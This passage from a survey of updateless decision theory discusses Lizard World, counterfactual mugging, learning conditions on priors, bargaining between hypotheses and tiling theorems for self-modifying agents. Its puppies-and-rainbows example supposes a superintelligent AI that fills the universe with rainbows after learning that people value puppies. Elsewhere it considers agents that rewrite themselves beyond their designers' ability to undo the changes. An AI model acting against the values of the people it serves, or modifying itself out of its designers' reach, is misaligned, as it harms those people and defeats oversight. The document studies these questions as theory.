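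Lizards with other preferences could interfere with any ordinary decision. Suppose they give $1 million to anyone who would go without an umbrella on Earth. Lizard World has a prior probability of 1%, and having an umbrella on Earth is worth $5,000 over a lifetime.

| Policy for Earth | In Lizard World (1%) | On Earth (99%) | Value ex ante | Value once the agent knows it is on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
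| Carry an umbrella | $0 | $5,000 | $4,950 | $5,000 |
| Go without | $1,000,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |

If an updater sees evidence that is a thousand times more likely on Earth than in Lizard World, its probability for Lizard World falls from 1% to about one in 100,000. A $1 million reward there then has an expected value of only about $10. A second, equally informative observation reduces that to about a cent, so the updater buys an umbrella.

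The updateless agent sees the same things and is just as sure that it is on Earth. But the lizards' reward depends on what it would do on Earth, so going without an umbrella has an ex ante value of $10,000 whatever the agent observes. It therefore keeps going without one and gets wet for the rest of its life.

As with early mistakes about mathematics, the harm comes only from hypotheses in which the agent's actions in one case affect what it gets in another, and a broad prior contains many such hypotheses.

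### Better priors and opposite lizards

In the comments, Dai asked whether the problem was specific to UDT. An updating agent might start out confident that a god who otherwise never intervenes will reward it after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. He suggested that the remedy for both agents is a reasonable prior, which would presumably give such beings little weight.

The comparison shows that updating does not solve every problem, since a god who never intervenes leaves no evidence to update on. Both agents are stuck with hypotheses that no evidence bears on, but an updateless agent is also stuck with hypotheses that the evidence has already refuted.

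Demski replied similarly that the designer of an updating agent can choose a prior under which evidence counts sensibly against strange gods, or give the agent direct feedback about what to expect from its actions. Neither measure reduces Lizard World's weight in the prior. A preference for simple worlds would help only if Lizard World were complicated, and he saw no particular reason to think it was.

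Dai's remedy becomes less effective as the reward grows. If the lizards offer $1 million, the agent carries its umbrella as long as its prior gives them a probability below about half a percent. If the prior gives them one chance in a million, they would have to offer about $5 billion to make the agent leave its umbrella behind. A good enough prior therefore protects an agent whose utilities have a modest upper limit, but an agent with no such limit could always imagine lizards that offer a larger reward.

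A limit on utility might help in another way. The lizards need not single out Earth, and their world may be simpler to describe if they judge agents by their conduct in many worlds. If they spread their $1 million evenly over a thousand worlds, most of them very improbable, then conduct on Earth earns only $1,000. That is worth $10 ex ante, far less than the umbrella is worth. But Demski points out that the lizards might reward only agents who do as they wish in every world, in which case the whole $1 million again depends on what the agent does about the umbrella.

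Another commenter observed that for every kind of lizard there may be an opposite kind, which rewards people for carrying umbrellas. If the two have equal weight, they cancel out. The weights don't have to match exactly for the agent to carry an umbrella. With 1% for the original lizards and 0.8% for their opposites, carrying one is worth $12,910 and going without $10,000. If the opposites have only 0.4%, carrying one is worth $8,930 and the agent goes without.

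Demski conceded that he had overstated his case, but he doubted that everything would cancel out. He now claimed that an updateless agent with a broad prior would probably often be influenced more by imaginary alternatives than by what it knows about its own world, unless someone had designed the prior with this problem in mind. Trivial choices would be the most affected, because a small imbalance can outweigh a small stake.

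Both replies make the prior hard to choose, because it has to be roughly right about bizarre worlds before any evidence comes in. An agent that updates can start with a badly skewed prior and let the evidence correct it.

### Requiring the agent to learn

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* states two conditions that would rule out permanent mistakes. *P*₀ denotes the agent's prior, and *P*ₙ denotes the probabilities it would have after updating on its first *n* observations.

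- Eventual learning: at each time *t*, the agent follows UDT with *P*ₘ as its prior, where *m* = *f*(*t*) and *f* grows without limit.
- Learning-UDT: for each *n*, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to *P*ₙ.

An agent that meets the first condition is updateless about recent events and updateful about old ones. Suppose it makes one observation a week, *f* is the logarithm to base 2, and Omega reveals its single coin toss in week 10. The agent pays until week 1,024, when it first takes the toss into account. By then it has paid about $101,000, and it never pays again. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent keeps paying, because the old probabilities it uses don't reflect that week's toss.

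The outcome again depends on how fast *f* grows. If *f*(*t*) = *t*, the agent simply updates, and if *f* grows very slowly, the agent may obey the lizards for most of its existence. It would also prefer, at the outset, to bind itself never to stop paying. Demski uses eventual learning to show that the claim "UDT solves counterfactual mugging" tacitly assumes an agent that has already learned it is in one. He does not present eventual learning as a requirement of rationality.

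Learning-UDT restricts the prior and leaves the decision rule unchanged. Since *P*₀ is one of the *P*ₙ, an agent that meets the condition ends up following its original prior and all its later probabilities at once, which is possible only if the same acts are eventually best under all of them. When Omega keeps asking about one toss, paying every week is best under *P*₀ and refusing every week is best under *P*₁₀, so no agent can satisfy both. The condition therefore excludes any prior that would have the agent pay forever in this game or obey the lizards for life. Other possible worlds may still influence the agent, but that influence must eventually end.

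In an imaginary dialogue, Demski raises the objection that an agent with a restricted prior is deluded unless the real world also limits such influence. He concedes for now that nothing in reality forbids an Omega who returns forever, and compares the restriction to learning theorists' frequent assumption that environments contain no deadly traps. They assume this because an agent can't explore safely if a single wrong step might be fatal, although real environments may contain such traps. Nobody has shown in general which priors are broad enough for an agent to learn to pay for new coins and still satisfy the condition.

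In *UDT1.01*, the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor (2024) defines an act's influence as the amount by which it changes the probability of an event in another situation, such as the agent's past or a world where a coin landed differently. Roughly, the agent does what works best in its present situation if that influence is small compared with the present situation's probability. If the influence is larger, the agent acts for the sake of the other situation. An agent outgrows its early commitments if the average ratio of influence to probability approaches zero over time.

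Influence is automatically limited if we assume that each act raises or lowers the chance of an event by a fixed amount, whatever the agent does on other occasions. A chance can't go above 100% or below zero, so at most 33 acts can each shift it by three percentage points. Under this assumption, the lizards could not give much weight to an umbrella on every one of ten thousand days. Lizards who reward only a perfect record violate the assumption, because the effect of one day's umbrella then depends on all the others. The limit also doesn't rule out Omega's weekly visits, because it applies to each event separately, and each week's payment on tails affects a different week's payment on heads.

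### Reasons and prior reasons

The critic in Demski's dialogue argues that a UDT agent passes up the locally best act only when it has a good reason, so requiring it to learn means requiring it to ignore good reasons. Demski answers that a reason supplied by the prior is good only if the prior is good.

The critic responds that an agent can't reject its own prior, since by its own calculations no other probabilities would serve it better. Demski replies that this holds only for alternatives the agent can write out in full. Alice can think Bob's probabilities are better than hers without knowing what they are, because he has seen more. She can think the same of her future self. In principle, she could treat Bob's probabilities as one more observation and plan for everything they might turn out to be. But if Bob's mind is as large as hers, she may not be able to represent all the possibilities.

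Demski then supposes that we know exactly what people value and have to give an AI a prior. We would want it to use ours, but nobody can write ours down. If we had narrowed it to two candidates, and acting on a compromise between them would be catastrophic by the standards of the right one, we would want the AI to find out which was ours and use it. Demski thinks people are in the same position as this AI, since we are still working out which prior we ought to endorse. He takes this as a reason to let an agent revise its prior without fully updating, as Macé and colleagues propose.

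A commenter could not see why the AI would need anything beyond ordinary UDT. In an example with two envelopes, one contains $100 and opening the other costs $10,000. A long calculation reveals which is which. Opening an envelope at random loses $4,950 on average, leaving both closed is worth nothing, and doing the calculation and then opening the right envelope is worth $100. An updateless agent therefore picks the policy of doing the calculation and acting on the result. Uncertainty about the right prior might work the same way.

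### Puppies and rainbows

Demski replied with an example that he later developed in *Geometric UDT* (2025). In his example, the designers of a superintelligent AI have established that people ultimately value either puppies or rainbows, with even odds. The AI will know which within three seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, while filling it with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies, because puppies are harder to make.

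The AI has four policies to choose from. How each policy scores depends on whether each hypothesis about human values is used to evaluate only what happens in the world where it is true, or also what the AI would do in the other world.

| Policy | Each hypothesis counts only its own world | Each hypothesis counts both worlds equally |
|---|---|---|
| Puppies in both worlds | 0.5 × 90 = 45 | 0.5 × (90 + 90) = 90 |
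| Rainbows in both worlds | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100 |
| Whichever people value | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95 | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95 |
| Whichever people do not value | 0 | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95 |

In the first version, the best policy is to find out what people value and make it, as the commenter expected. In the second, the best policy is to make rainbows whatever the evidence shows, so the AI fills people's universe with rainbows even though it discovers within three seconds that they value puppies.

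The AI stops learning only if each hypothesis gives enough weight to what happens in the other world. Let *w* be that weight, relative to the weight the hypothesis gives its own world. Rainbows everywhere are then worth 50 × (1 + *w*), which exceeds 95 only when *w* is above 0.9, so with Demski's figures the other world must count almost as much as the hypothesis's own. But the threshold is the smaller payoff divided by the larger, so it can be much lower. If a universe of puppies were worth 1 and a universe of rainbows 100, a weight of just over 1% would be enough. The most dangerous hypotheses are therefore those on which something very easy to produce is valuable.

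Demski points out that a utility function could count things in other worlds, because one world can contain facts about another. For example, somebody in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world. Even without a simulation, if mathematical statements are true or false, then mathematics contains a description of both worlds, and a utility function could count the puppies described there. Beliefs can have the same effect, if a being like Omega creates or destroys puppies in one world depending on what the AI would do in the other.

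A designer could give such hypotheses no weight. Demski doesn't want to, because human values may be like this. Someone who hates cruelty, for example, may well think it would be bad even in a world where people had come to value it.

One commenter thought that making rainbows everywhere was the right answer. The commenter argued that if, under both hypotheses, it doesn't matter which world the outcome happens in, there is no point in finding out which world this is, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed, provided that even odds fully describe what people want. But he meant a case where people have true values and don't yet know what they are. In that case, rainbows everywhere would be an avoidable catastrophe for people who turn out to love puppies.

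The commenter argued that people with values of this kind would want them satisfied in both worlds, and Demski granted that expected value, calculated from their present uncertainty, favours rainbows. By people's true values, making rainbows everywhere scores either 200 or 0, while making what people value scores 100 or 90. Making rainbows everywhere therefore has the higher average, though only making what people value avoids a disastrous outcome in both worlds. Someone who insists on avoiding disaster in this way wants more than the highest expected value according to the prior, which is all that UDT offers.

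### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's own remedy, Geometric UDT, is to choose a policy as though each hypothesis had a negotiator. If the negotiators fail to agree, the agent does what an updating agent would have done. The agent picks the policy that maximizes the product of the negotiators' gains over this fallback, which is the Nash bargaining solution.

In the second version of the puppy example, the fallback scores 90 under the puppy hypothesis and 100 under the rainbow hypothesis. More puppies always mean fewer rainbows, so there is nothing to trade. The AI makes what people value, or does something that scores equally well under both hypotheses. It can't make rainbows everywhere, because that would score zero under the puppy hypothesis.

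Bargaining also changes the best policy in the repeated mugging. In a rough calculation from 2024, Demski gave the agent $500, let Omega make five offers, and multiplied the agent's final wealth on heads by its final wealth on tails. The product is highest if the agent accepts two offers and then stops, which gives $20,500 × $300, or 6.15 million. Accepting three gives slightly less. Accepting none gives 250,000, and accepting all five gives zero because the agent has nothing left on tails.

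That calculation used a fallback of no money. With the fallback in *Geometric UDT*, the agent's behaviour depends on how the prior is divided into hypotheses. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, the negotiator for tails can only lose from paying, and the agent always refuses. If a single hypothesis covers both outcomes, its negotiator gains $4,950 on average from paying, and the agent pays. Choosing the hypotheses therefore comes close to choosing what the agent should be updateless about, a question the theory was supposed to settle.

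Demski notes another weakness, which arises when two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes. Any gain for one is then a loss for the other, so at least one of them always gains nothing or loses, and the rule can't favour even a change that benefits every other hypothesis and leaves these two unaffected. Very broad sets of hypotheses, which machine learning tends to produce, will commonly contain such opposites. He suggests bargaining only within a coalition of hypotheses that very probably includes the truth about human values, but he has not worked out how to choose the coalition.

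### How far back should the commitments reach?

A prior is a set of beliefs held at some time, and defenders of updatelessness disagree about which time. Wyeth (2025) reports in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* asking many of them over a week without getting an agreed answer.

The date matters because updating usually makes priors unimportant eventually. Suppose one person starts out thinking Lizard World is 1% likely and another thinks it is 50% likely. After they see evidence that is a million times more likely on Earth than in Lizard World, their probabilities fall to about one in a hundred million and one in a million, so both can ignore it. Wyeth accepts that reasonable priors tend to converge this way, but objects that updatelessness removes this reassurance. If the two people are updateless, they still give Lizard World weights of 1% and 50% after seeing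 the evidence.

On the strictest view, an agent should keep every commitment it would have wanted to make at the earliest possible moment, even before it existed, because somebody may have studied its code when deciding whether to create it, much as the father in Schwarz's Procreation decides whether to have a son. But at that moment the agent would have known only what it could establish by pure reason. It would not have known whether there were lizards or people, so its conduct would depend entirely on how much weight it gave each conceivable world.

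A defender might answer that such an agent would do best on average across all mathematically possible universes. Wyeth sees no direct reason to believe that those universes exist. He also doubts that any practical agent could reason about them, and expects agents that care only about our universe to outcompete any that try to. People arrived at their theories of agency by considering the agents around them, so it is unclear what would remain of those theories if we assumed total ignorance.

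Wyeth finds it more sensible to set the starting point shortly after the agent's creation, when it knows the basic facts about its universe. He argues that the agent could not simply make all its commitments then, because no real agent could think through them all at once. It has to work out later what it should have committed to earlier.

If the agent uses its old beliefs about the world, as this answer proposes, it may seem natural for it to use its old mathematical beliefs too, including the mistaken ones. Wyeth objects that the agent could then follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics, and writes, "I just would not build a robot that way."

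Suppose a newly built agent carelessly puts the chance that some hundred-digit number is prime at 90%, when only about one in 230 numbers of that size is. The number is not prime, so each week Omega asks the agent for $100. Omega explains that if the number had been prime, it would have paid $200 a week to anyone who would pay the $100 when the number is not prime. By the agent's first estimate, agreeing to pay is worth 0.9 × $200 − 0.1 × $100 = $170 a week. If the estimate had been one in 230, it would have been worth about −$99. The agent then tests the number, which takes an ordinary computer a fraction of a second, but it goes on paying $5,200 a year because of its first estimate.

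### Which versions can outgrow a mistake

In UDT as Dai introduced it (UDT1), the agent ranks its outputs by its current mathematical intuition, which is why it takes both boxes from a predictor it can simulate. A better intuition would correct the careless guess about the prime number. Wyeth's claim that this version uses old mathematical beliefs is therefore too broad. The mathematical half of the objection applies instead to logical updatelessness, which some theorists adopted to get the million from that predictor.

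| Version | Can ignorance about the universe mislead it permanently? | Can an early mathematical mistake mislead it permanently? |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest possible prior, with early mathematical beliefs | Yes | Yes |
| Earliest possible prior, with current mathematical beliefs | Yes | No |
| Prior from a later date, when the agent knows the basic facts | Only about what it had not yet learned | Only if it also keeps its mathematical beliefs from that date |
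| Eventual learning | No, though the delay may be very long | No, though the delay may be very long |
| Open-minded updatelessness | Only if it never reconsiders the probability at fault | Only if it never reconsiders the probability at fault |

Meacham's cohesive decision theory, with the ur-priors he prefers, belongs in the second row. This may not trouble objective Bayesians, who can expect the correct ur-prior to deal with lizards properly, but subjective Bayesians have no such assurance.

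Policy selection with a logical inductor does not make an agent's mathematical mistakes permanent, because the early stage of the inductor that the agent uses to choose its policy keeps advancing. But it advances slowly, so a mistake can determine the agent's choices long after the inductor has corrected it.

Open-mindedness is harder to classify. Lizard World was already in the prior, so the agent does not discover a new possibility when it sees no lizards. In a comment on Demski's essay, one of the proposal's originators explained that it also allowed an agent to revise its prior by reflecting on how to set priors. An agent could then conclude that it should never have assigned Lizard World a probability of 1%. But it has to reach that conclusion by reasoning about what was plausible beforehand, because relying on the absence of lizards would be updating.

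Wyeth allows that there may be a solution within UDT and would be glad to learn of one. It might be a prior constructed so carefully that almost every commitment looks bad until the agent is clever enough to judge it.

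## Whether agents would become or remain updateless, since 2024

Defenders answer the bomb, crash and lizard cases with a general argument. An agent that follows some other theory and can rewrite its own program can foresee that its later self will do things it would now like to prevent, such as refusing to pay Omega once the coin has landed tails. It can prevent them by making itself updateless. If every rational agent would do this given the chance, critics can't easily dismiss the resulting behaviour as irrational.

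Dai has also concluded that if making this change is usually worthwhile, most agents that ever exist will descend from agents that made it, and hardly any will still be updating. He was discussing how to update on facts about which observer one is, and he found it strange that such updating could be philosophically correct when almost no one would be doing it.

### What a self-modifying agent would keep

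A CDT or EDT agent would bind itself, but would choose its commitments using the beliefs it has at the time. Suppose an EDT agent can rewrite itself on Monday. Omega tossed one coin on Sunday, which the agent knows landed tails, and will toss another on Tuesday. On Monday, Tuesday's toss is still a good bet but Sunday's is already lost, so the agent writes a program that pays for Tuesday's coin but not for Sunday's. A UDT agent whose prior dates from before Sunday pays for both.

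A CDT agent keeps even fewer commitments, because it sees no point in trying to influence predictions already made. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* gives the example of a predictor in Newcomb's problem who examines the agent's DNA at birth. The agent can only rewrite itself after this prediction is made, so its new program takes both boxes.

Each of these agents takes Monday's beliefs as its prior and becomes updateless only about what it has yet to learn. An EDT agent that has already seen good evidence that it is on Earth won't bind itself to please the lizards. So the argument from self-modification supports the claim that an agent should bind itself when doing so looks worthwhile, which most critics already accept, but it gives the agent no reason to follow a prior it has already abandoned.

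Similarly, DiGiovanni replied to Dai that the updateless majority would refrain from updating because their predecessors bound them to. Someone with no such predecessor is in a different position, so it isn't surprising if it is best for her to act differently.

### Stopping at Son of EDT

Decision theorists on LessWrong call the agent that EDT would choose to turn itself into "Son of EDT". Wyeth, in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, suggests that the search for a better theory could end with this agent. The agent uses everything it knows to decide which commitments to make, and then makes them. It does well in problems like Newcomb's if it anticipated them, which he thinks is all we can reasonably ask. He expects it to act about as sensibly as a UDT agent, except perhaps around the moment of its creation.

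He also suspects that people who argue about decision theory already reason this way, using what they know about agents in this universe to ask which policy would make the best agent. If so, they probably could not arrive at anything better than Son of EDT. A designer who reasoned this way might still build an updateless agent, but she would give it a prior based on her present knowledge.

Wyeth admits that his proposal inherits UDT's troubles if the agent can modify itself freely from birth. Suppose a new EDT agent gives Lizard World a probability of 1% and can rewrite itself before it looks around. It then commits to never using an umbrella. One good look at Earth would have changed its mind, but the agent has a reason not to look first, because looking would keep it from making a commitment that is worthwhile by its current beliefs.

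The danger may be smaller for mathematical mistakes. Each time the agent modifies itself, it can use all the mathematics it has worked out by then, and it may need to do a lot of mathematics before it concludes that it should modify itself. Wyeth adds that letting a newly created agent modify itself is unsafe under any decision theory unless someone can undo the changes and restart it. This is good advice for designers, but the safety then comes from the designer rather than from EDT.

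Son of EDT also lacks a tidy definition. EDT determines the agent's first modification, but the modified agent might modify itself again, and the changes could become increasingly arcane. Wyeth suspects that we could still understand the result well enough to analyse the problems we care about. He also concedes that there may be no useful unified theory of rationality.

### Proving that an agent would leave itself alone

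A theory avoids this series of changes if its followers don't want to change. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that a set of an agent's properties "tiles" if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them, so that they repeat over time like tiles across a plane. The paper treats the agent at each decision as a separate party. An earlier party trusts a later one if it wouldn't prefer to modify the later party when given the chance.

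CDT does not tile, because a CDT agent would bind itself to one-box before Newcomb's predictor makes her prediction. EDT does not tile either. An EDT agent might want to deter attacks by promising costly retaliation, but it knows it won't retaliate if deterrence fails, so it would like to bind itself. *Seeking Collaborators*, which sets out Demski's research agenda, describes tiling as a severe requirement that eliminates many theories that might otherwise seem good.

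An agent that follows UDT seems to have no need for commitments, since it already does what it would have committed to do. In 2024 Demski still called this a conjecture, and he and his colleagues knew of no published proof when they wrote their own proof.

Their proofs treat self-modification as a special kind of action that fixes how the agent will respond to some other observation. For every such action, there is a pretended version that looks the same from outside. A robot might take a soldering iron to its own circuits, for example, or only go through the motions. Any policy π that includes self-modification therefore has a counterpart, eff(π), in which the agent only pretends to modify itself and then behaves as the modification would have made it behave. The main assumption, Policy Fairness, is that the world responds only to this behaviour:

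*E*(*U* | π) = *E*(*U* | eff(π))

An agent using UDT1.1, which compares whole policies, therefore never strictly prefers one that includes self-modification, because the matching policy without self-modification achieves just as much.

Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because UDT1.1 settles everything in one calculation, so there is no later decision for the agent to trust. A real agent has to do new thinking in new situations. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff proposed in 2013 that a good tiling result should allow for this. Under their "Vingean Principle", the earlier agent cannot work out what the later one will do, and has to trust it based on more abstract knowledge about how it decides.

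### Trusting a choice not yet made

Dai's original version, UDT1, fits this principle better because it chooses one response at a time and can be uncertain about its other responses. But it sometimes fails to coordinate with itself. For example, it can take $10 whichever way a coin lands, even though a policy of always taking $20 would have paid more. An agent that noticed this problem could want to modify itself to use UDT1.1.

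One theorem for UDT1 simply assumes such cases away. Whenever some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its responses must also look at least as good when considered separately. Demski and colleagues call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" by the agent that its own decisions are good. They therefore prove another theorem, in which the agent reasons about how its later self will decide. It has five assumptions:

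| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A self-modifying action changes the response to just one other observation and can't force further modifications |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Forcing a later response is worth the same as pretending to force it and then giving that response anyway |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent expects "whatever response turns out best" to be worth at least as much as the best response it could name |
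| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the later response that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair of responses |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow UDT1 |

Let *m* be an action that forces the later response *b*, and let *m̂* be the pretended version. Let *a* range over actions that involve no self-modification, and *b*′ over possible later responses. The proof runs as follows:

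*E*(*U* | *m*) = *E*(*U* | *m̂*, *b*)

≤ max *E*(*U* | *a*, *b*′)

≤ max *E*(*U* | *a*, whichever *b*′ is best)

= max *E*(*U* | *a*)

The first line follows from Fine-Grained Fairness. The second holds because the best pair of responses is at least as good as any particular pair. The third follows from Faith in Joint Argmax. The fourth follows from the last two assumptions, because the agent knows it will choose the best later response anyway and so can't gain by forcing a response in advance.

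The agent in this proof need not know what it will do later, but it must estimate very accurately how well it will do. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, which comes close to breaking the Vingean Principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* shows that the theorem still holds approximately if the estimate is slightly wrong. If the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most ε, it prefers self-modification by at most ε. The same notes argue that these errors average out to zero as the agent learns, but this needs further assumptions about how the agent's situations are connected.

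Both sides of every inequality use the same prior, so the theorems can't show whether the prior is good. Under these assumptions, an agent that obeys lizards has no more desire to change than an agent with sensible beliefs. The theorems also apply only to agents that are already updateless, so they give an EDT agent on Monday no reason to return to the beliefs it held before Sunday.

### When an updateless agent uses evidence

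Demski and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with limited computing time has a "terrible" prior, because it hasn't had time to think. A UDT1.1 agent sometimes acts as if it had updated, and they hope to use this to limit the damage.

In their example, Omega's coin has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely. Omega lets the agent watch some demonstration tosses before the real one. If the real toss goes against the agent, Omega asks for $10. Otherwise, Omega pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid the $10 after losing the toss.

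If Omega asks what the agent would have done after seeing the same demonstrations, the best policy is to pay unless the demonstrations put the chance of losing above 10/11. An agent following this policy refuses after ten demonstration tosses if all of them go against it. If Omega instead averages over all the demonstrations the agent might have seen, and pays with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, the best policy is to pay regardless of what the demonstrations show. This is because being willing to pay in any one case raises the chance of getting $100 in all of them.

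The agent updates on the demonstrations if Omega does so in its reasoning, and otherwise ignores them. Demski and colleagues want agents to treat mathematical discoveries the same way, using a better calculation unless they have a good reason to ignore it. But it isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent has only thought for longer. They suggest treating the agent's complete list of current probabilities as the observation. In a logical inductor, though, a statement of that list is far longer than any statement the inductor has assigned a probability to so far. The researcher Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that deals with this problem. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more conditions would be enough for a tiling theorem, but they haven't proved one.

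### A successor with different correlations

A commenter on Demski's 2024 essay argued that the tiling conjecture was probably false. The argument comes from an example in Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, where Alice and Bob each choose a successor to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each successor can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice and Bob can each send either a program that always defects or an updateless EDT agent. Neither side will observe anything about what the other does.

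Alice thinks two updateless successors would almost certainly act alike, and that there is an even chance Bob will send one. She also thinks her choice of successor is no evidence about what Bob or his successor will do.

| | What Alice expects |
|---|---|
| She sends an updateless successor, which cooperates | 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 |
| She sends a defector | 0.5 × $10 = $5 |

The updateless successor would cooperate because its cooperation is evidence that Bob's successor cooperates too. Alice's choice of successor gives her no such evidence, so she sees the $1 as wasted and sends a defector. If Bob reasons the same way, both get nothing, whereas two updateless successors would have earned each side $9.

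Finnveden concludes that Son of EDT is not updateless EDT, at least when agents can't predict or observe one another. Son of EDT cooperates with agents whose choices were correlated with its parent's choice, but doesn't help others merely because their choices are correlated with its own.

The commenter thought that the same problem would lead an updateless agent to modify itself. Its decision today about what program to run tomorrow is separate from the decision it will make tomorrow, which may, by its prior, be correlated with things that today's decision is not. The agent would then not want its later self to act on those correlations. For example, a person's decision about how to program an AI is probably correlated mostly with the decisions of other people and other evolved creatures. When the AI makes the same decision a thousand years later, using a computer the size of Jupiter, its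 decision is probably correlated mostly with those of other superintelligent AIs.

Demski replied that every tiling result depends on assumptions, so the useful question is when a theory tiles. He would rule out the counterexample by assuming that a later act has the same correlations as an earlier act that forces it. He thought this assumption was in the spirit of UDT, because the theory is meant for worlds where outcomes depend on an agent's policy and not on how it arrived at that policy. The commenter agreed that the assumption would work but doubted that it was usually true. Demski accepted that UDT might need generalising. He would count it as a success if, without the assumption, a UDT agent at least chose a sensible successor.

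The 2025 theorem assumes Fine-Grained Fairness, which serves the purpose Demski described. Alice expects $5 from Bob's side if she forces her successor to defect, but nothing if she learns that an updateless successor chose to defect. Fine-Grained Fairness requires these two values to be equal, so the theorem doesn't apply to her. Whether real agents would remain updateless therefore depends partly on how often their early and late decisions are correlated with different things, which neither side has shown.

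### Which problems can an agent be in?

Some critics propose that the theories don't conflict, because CDT and EDT are about which act is best and UDT is about which policy is best. Demski has since rejected this proposal and offered an argument for UDT that doesn't rely on tiling.

He criticizes the usual idea of a decision problem as an agent's beliefs and the acts available to it, which he would call only a "decision-point". He thinks of a decision procedure as something a designer puts into a problem to see how well the procedure does. The problem may call the procedure at several decision-points, including imaginary ones, but has no access to its code. The problem then outputs a complete history of what happened and a utility.

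On this view, some problems can't accurately describe some agents. In the smoking lesion case, a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, and CDT recommends smoking. A CDT agent that knows this about itself expects to smoke whether or not it has the lesion, so it can't also believe that smoking is a sign of cancer for agents like itself. Demski calls a problem "calibrated" for an agent if the beliefs the problem gives the agent match what happens when the agent faces it. He thinks it is unfair to blame an agent for choosing badly when the problem describes its situation wrongly.

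He considers two conditions. Roughly, *observation calibration* requires the agent's beliefs after an observation to match what happens in the worlds where it really makes that observation. Omega may still ask what the agent would do on seeing something it never sees. *Subjective-state calibration* is stricter. It requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate whenever anyone consults the agent, even in Omega's imagination, so Omega may imagine only agents who know they might be imaginary.

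The two conditions favour different sides in the problem with transparent boxes. Under observation calibration, the predictor can consult an agent that is certain it sees a million dollars, even if the real box turns out to be empty. Updating agents then do worse on average than UDT agents.

Under subjective-state calibration, the agent knows only that it seems to see a million dollars. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the predictor is imagining it, and it cares about the real agent's money. If the agent is imaginary, leaving the $1,000 gets the real agent $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. If the agent is real, leaving the $1,000 costs it $1,000. On average, leaving the $1,000 gets the real agent 0.5 × $999,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,000 more, so even a CDT agent leaves it.

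Demski leans towards observation calibration because it seems to allow more problems, including ones with powerful predictors, though he could imagine concluding that the two conditions are equally general. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* gives some reason to doubt that they are equally general. It shows that suitable beliefs about being a simulation let CDT endorse the best policy in a wide class of problems where other parts of the world respond smoothly to the agent's policy. But in some problems where those responses can jump abruptly, no reasonable beliefs of this kind always work.

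Demski also judges agents by their average result over the whole problem, so someone can accept observation calibration and still reject the rest of his argument. If the predictor were perfect, calibration would be enough to dismiss Bomb, because an agent that takes Left could never see a bomb. But MacAskill's predictor occasionally errs, so such an agent can see one, and which average to use is again in dispute.

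Demski also concedes that, although UDT finds the best procedure for any one calibrated problem, it doesn't supply a single procedure that is best in all of them. A problem specifies the agent's current beliefs but not its prior, so the agent has to bring its own prior, which may be a bad one. EDT requires only the agent's current beliefs, and CDT requires those plus information about what causes what. One remedy would be to include the prior in the problem's specification, which Demski notes would give a form of open-minded updatelessness.

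Demski also argues from how agents occur in nature. A shark's skin helps it glide and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats, and in general an agent's parts serve shared purposes. He concludes that good advice should not set one of an agent's decisions against another. But he allows that an agent may be unsure what it ultimately cares about, and that the answer may depend on facts about its world. If it cares only about the real world, it may treat the result of Omega's coin flip as one of those facts and refuse to pay. He hasn't fully worked out this idea, but it allows for positions between updating on everything and updating on nothing.

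### Choosing what to ignore

Soto described the range of such positions in February 2024. An agent can commit to ignoring any set of facts it might learn. With three facts, there are eight possible commitments, from ignoring nothing to ignoring everything. They form a lattice, in which one commitment is above another if it covers all the same facts and at least one more. Some can't be ranked against each other, since an agent that ignores only the first fact is neither more nor less updateless than one that ignores only the second.

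Consider an agent that might ignore how Omega's coin landed, or whether it lives on Earth or in Lizard World, where the lizards reward people who would go without umbrellas on Earth:

| What the agent ignores | Omega asks for $100 after tails | It might rain on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Refuses | Carries an umbrella |
| How the coin landed | Pays | Carries an umbrella |
| Which world it is in | Refuses | Goes without |
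| Both | Pays | Goes without |

An agent that ignores only how the coin landed gets the ex ante benefit of paying Omega and still stays dry. If it also takes into account what is in the boxes before choosing, it avoids burning to death in Bomb. But this requires someone to know in advance that the coin is the right thing to ignore.

Real agents can't list everything they might learn, so Soto has them commit to a program that determines what information they take into account. They have to choose the program for its general features, without knowing everything it will accept or reject. Studying it more closely could teach them something they would have done better to ignore. Soto doubts that refining the formalism would show which commitment to choose, and thinks people will have to examine the particular kinds of information involved.

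*Geometric UDT* leaves the choice to its hypotheses' negotiators, who maximise the product of their gains over updating. If β is the updating agent's policy and *H* is a hypothesis, the gain for *H* from a policy π is:

*E*(*U* | π, *H*) − *E*(*U* | β, *H*)

A commenter noticed that maximising the product needs an extra condition, because two losses multiply to a positive number. A policy that loses 10 under each of two hypotheses would score 100 and beat a policy that gains 5 under each, which would score 25. The agent therefore has to exclude any policy that does worse than updating under at least one hypothesis.

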